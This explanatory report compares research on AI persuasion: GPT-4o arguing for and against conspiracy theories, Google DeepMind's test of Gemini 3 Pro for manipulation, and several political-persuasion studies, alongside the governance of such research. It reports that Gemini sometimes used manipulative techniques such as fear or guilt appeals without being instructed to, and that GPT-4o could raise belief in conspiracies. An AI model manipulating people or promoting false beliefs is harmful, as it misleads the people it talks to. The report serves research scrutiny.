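*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came from researchers at several universities and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. Its three experiments involved 2,724 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it.

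In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard version produced similar results. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it remained about as good at arguing against conspiracy theories, but the effect of its arguments for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.8.

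That fall occurred partly because the model refused to argue for the theory, or argued against it, in about 15% of conversations. The experiments also used only one family of models, and the researchers measured belief immediately after the conversation. They corrected the false claims straight afterwards, which was responsible but makes it impossible to know how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

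The team put all the conversations online for anyone to browse. Rand is a senior author here too, so of the teams he has worked with, one withholds transcripts, another considers requests for them and this one publishes them. His own views on openness cannot explain these differences. The subject and the partners seem to matter more, which suggests that the institute's ban on sharing is a choice it could change, at least for some studies.

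### A company testing its own model

Google DeepMind paid for and ran the study in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The study tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The company's ethics committee was internal, like the institute's Research Assurance Board, but independent academics chaired it.

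Participants either talked to the model or turned over cards with written arguments. In one version of the conversation, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive people. Another AI model judged the replies about public policy and found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of them in the first version and 8.8% in the second.

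More manipulation did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health, where some of its results were no better than the cards'.

The company has an interest in the outcome because it used this method for the safety information it published with Gemini 3. It still reported an unfavourable result: its model sometimes used manipulative techniques without being told to. The researchers published their test materials and said they aimed to release the data. Until they do, outsiders can repeat the experiment but cannot check the original analysis.

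The Indian participants are the study's most useful addition, since the institute has tested persuasion only in Britain. In 22 of 24 comparisons, their responses differed significantly from those of participants in Britain or the United States. However, when the researchers compared countries, they combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had seen the cards. The differences may therefore show that Indians were more or less willing to take certain actions in general, not that AI affected them differently.

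### Where the findings agree and clash

| Question | The institute's experiments | Other experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Can a short conversation change political opinions? | Yes | Yes, in the *Nature*, Yale and Google DeepMind studies |
| How much remains after about a month? | 36% to 42% | About a third in the *Nature* study |
| Does personalisation help? | Slightly | No significant effect in the *Nature* study's Polish experiment |
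| Do facts make AI more persuasive? | Yes | Yes in the *Nature* study; no overall gain in the Yale study |
| Do false claims make AI more persuasive? | No sign of it | Accuracy made AI worse at promoting conspiracy theories |
| Does AI make people more likely to act? | Yes, for petitions and small donations | On public policy, Google DeepMind found an effect for petitions but not donations |

The first answer is the best supported, because teams with different funders, participants and models all reached it. The findings on personalisation are also compatible, because an experiment with about 2,000 Poles would not have detected an effect as small as the one in the *Science* study.

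The disagreement about donations may come from the choice of control group. The institute's control participants talked about something unrelated, while Google DeepMind's read arguments for the same position as the AI. An AI could be more persuasive than an unrelated conversation but no more persuasive than well-written arguments. The institute also used real organisations for the donations, while Google DeepMind invented its charities and told participants so afterwards.

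The results on accuracy are easier to reconcile. A model can usually find true facts to support either side of a dispute about taxes or planning, so it can persuade almost as well without falsehoods. Far fewer true facts support the claim that a government faked the Moon landings. The institute's finding may therefore hold for ordinary policy disputes but fail where the evidence is mostly on one side.

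The disagreement over facts is more serious. In the Yale study, the *Science* team's instruction to provide information lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The evidence that it helped other models is much weaker. In the first experiment, it added 0.7 points for Claude and 0.8 for Grok, well within the margin of error.

The Yale team also rated how heavily each conversation in its second experiment relied on sources, evidence and numbers. These ratings were almost unrelated to how far people changed their minds, whereas the *Science* team found that strategies with more claims tended to be more persuasive. Neither team randomly varied the amount of evidence itself. The *Nature* team came closer by telling the AI not to use facts, which made it much less persuasive. But that instruction, which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing",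 also banned critical thinking and rational argument, so it may have weakened the AI in several ways at once.

### Why shared authors matter

Rand and Hause Lin worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, so the agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation. Lin was lead author of the *Nature* study and helped run the models for the *Science* one. Science Media Centre Spain mentioned the overlap when it presented the two studies together.

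The experiments used different participants in different countries, so a chance result in one would not have caused the same result in the other, but a mistaken assumption could affect both. For example, both teams measured accuracy by having an AI model with web access score individual claims. If that method gives scores that are too low for a certain kind of claim, using it twice will not reveal the problem.

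An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of two studies has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both studies have one is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that affects both studies, and that each one's total risk is still 20%. The chance that both are flawed becomes:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111² ≈ 0.11

The second study still adds evidence, but the risk that both are wrong is almost three times as high as it first appeared.

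Other overlaps in the field are less direct. Three people who worked on the *Nature* study also worked on the conspiracy experiments. Lujain Ibrahim, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, had earlier written about AI persuasion with Hackenburg. Vargiu and Nai, who wrote the commentary that *Nature* printed, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), had refereed the paper and recommended it. They knew the work well, but their praise was not a fresh assessment.

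The Yale study is the best outside test of the *Science* findings so far. Its three authors had not worked on either of the other papers, though they thanked Rand for comments. Its results supported the broad claim that chatbots change political opinions but challenged a more specific claim about how they do it.

### Meta's partnership with academics

The closest precedent for the institute's way of working is a collaboration between a company and academics. Before the 2020 American election, Meta, then called Facebook, invited outside academics to work with its own researchers on a study of how Facebook and Instagram affect politics.

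According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the founders of Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between companies and academics, recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker to Meta. Stroud and Tucker then assembled a group of 17 academics. They agreed with Meta in advance that they would publish whatever they found without interference. Meta stressed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had not paid the academics, although it bore the costs of the research.

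The experiments were possible only because Meta could change what people saw. One experiment, which included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, tested a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of letting an algorithm choose and order them. This feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources but did not measurably change their political attitudes over three months. In another, removing reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of political news.

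Meta's staff handled the raw user data. Other researchers can apply through an archive at the University of Michigan to use data without names, either to study elections or to check the published results. The institute could offer this kind of controlled access to its transcripts.

The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed the work throughout. He assessed it in *Independence by Permission*, published in *Science* in 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes his conclusion that the studies were rigorous, transparent and ethical. But Wagner also argued that the project was "not a model for future industry academy collaborations", because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary, one of his main objections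 was that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

Wagner's distinction also applies to the institute, since it decides which experiments to pay for. The British academics had more freedom in one respect, because anyone with enough money can use a commercial chatbot, whereas only Meta could alter Facebook's feed. But the institute has not appointed an equivalent of Wagner, so the public has no outside account of how its teams make decisions.

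The academics were free to publish, but Meta still promoted its own interpretation. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta’s platforms alone cause" harmful polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Wagner and some of the researchers strongly disagreed with Clegg. Officials at *Science* also thought Meta had overstated or misrepresented some findings. The journal had headlined its coverage "Wired to Split" and refused Meta's request to add a question mark.

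Outside researchers later objected that the feed study had not reported 63 emergency changes, which Meta called "break-glass" measures, that the company made to its feed around the election. These changes affected the control group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of posts in the ordinary feed come from untrustworthy sources, that the emergency measures cut this to 3%, and that the figure for the newest-first feed is 5%. The experiment would then show the algorithm reducing untrustworthy content by two percentage points, when the reduction in normal times is one.

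*Science* published a formal correction to the feed paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, on 6 December 2024 (Guess, 2024). The correction does not by itself mean that the critics were right about the emergency measures. Their objection is as much about what the results mean as about whether the calculations were accurate, since results that are correct for an unusual period can mislead about an ordinary one.

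The institute's studies face a milder version of the same problem, because a company could update a chatbot during an experiment. The *Science* team reduced this risk by identifying the versions of GPT-4o by date.

### What government nudge trials show about selective publication

Governments were running large experiments on the public long before chatbots became popular. "Nudge units" are teams that test small changes in how public services communicate, such as rewording a letter that reminds people to renew a benefit. Many take advice from academics or employ them temporarily.

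In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos compared trials by two nudge units in the United States with similar trials in academic journals. One unit, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, belonged to the federal government. The other was the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team, which had begun in Britain's Cabinet Office. The branch worked mainly with American cities. Linos had previously worked there, so roles overlap in this field too.

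Nudges in trials published in academic journals increased the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest comes from differences in the kinds of nudge.

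Selective publication exaggerates effects more when samples are small. Suppose a nudge increases take-up by 2 points, and a small trial estimates this effect with a standard error of 3 points. A positive estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 3, or about 5.9 points. If journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate from such trials will be at least 2.9 times the true effect. A trial with a standard error of 0.3 points will nearly always produce a significant result close to the true 2 points, so selective publication will add little bias.

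Large samples and preregistration protect the institute's published experiments well against this problem, but neither helps if the institute finishes a study and never publishes it.

DellaVigna and Linos could measure the problem because both nudge units gave them every trial, including the failures. No comparable public list exists for the institute's studies on people. A register with the title, starting date and outcome of each study would let outsiders make the same check, and it need not contain sensitive data. A public body can provide this sort of record, as the nudge units did, and it can be more informative than a few papers in leading journals.

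The results from nudge trials show that effects in published research can shrink a great deal once governments count every trial and test people in ordinary conditions. The persuasion effects in the *Science* study are not necessarily six times too large, however, because that study measured opinions during a paid survey, while a nudge trial usually measures whether people do something in everyday life.

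### Other governments

Canada separates officials from researchers more than Britain does. Its government set up an AI safety institute in November 2024 and gave part of the research programme to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds academics. This is closer to an ordinary grant system than to the British arrangement. The Canadian council that helped fund the *Nature* study works in a similar way.

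In the United States, the nearest equivalent of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center has mainly tested models for security risks. NIST has also run a pilot programme in which people tried out AI applications so that its staff could study how the systems behaved in use. The pilot tested evaluation methods and was much smaller than the British persuasion experiments.

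The European Commission is a closer parallel, because its Joint Research Centre employs scientists who publish under their own names. In 2025, they reported an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany that tested whether human supervision prevents discrimination when AI gives advice on hiring and lending. The experiment studied how AI affects people's decisions, but not their political opinions.

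Singapore placed its AI safety institute inside Nanyang Technological University, so a researcher there can work for both the national institute and the university without belonging to two separate organisations. This makes the connection between them clearer to readers than dual affiliation does, but it provides no more independence.

None of these four is known for a series of very large persuasion experiments co-authored by government staff. Britain's arrangement is unusual but not necessarily unique, because smaller or unpublished studies may exist.

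### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who pays and who chooses the questions | Who can check the results | Who risks their credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute with universities | Mainly government money; staff and academics choose within the institute's remit | Anyone can check the numbers; the institute withholds nearly all transcripts | Lead authors most, then the institute |
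| University-led (*Nature* and Yale studies) | Research councils or a charity pay; academics choose | For the *Nature* study, anyone can check the numbers and researchers can request transcripts | The academics and, for the *Nature* study, the journal |
| Universities with a non-profit (conspiracy study) | Academics and FAR.AI staff choose | Anyone can read the conversations | The academics and FAR.AI |
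| Company alone (Google DeepMind) | The company pays and chooses | Anyone can reuse the test materials; the company aims to release the data | The company, which also benefits from reassuring results |
| Company with universities (Meta) | Meta pays; academics choose within limits set by Meta | Approved researchers can use an archive; Meta controls the raw data | The academics, Meta and the journals |
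| Government nudge units | Public bodies pay; officials choose with academic advice | DellaVigna and Linos could compare every trial, published or not | The units and the public bodies they advise |
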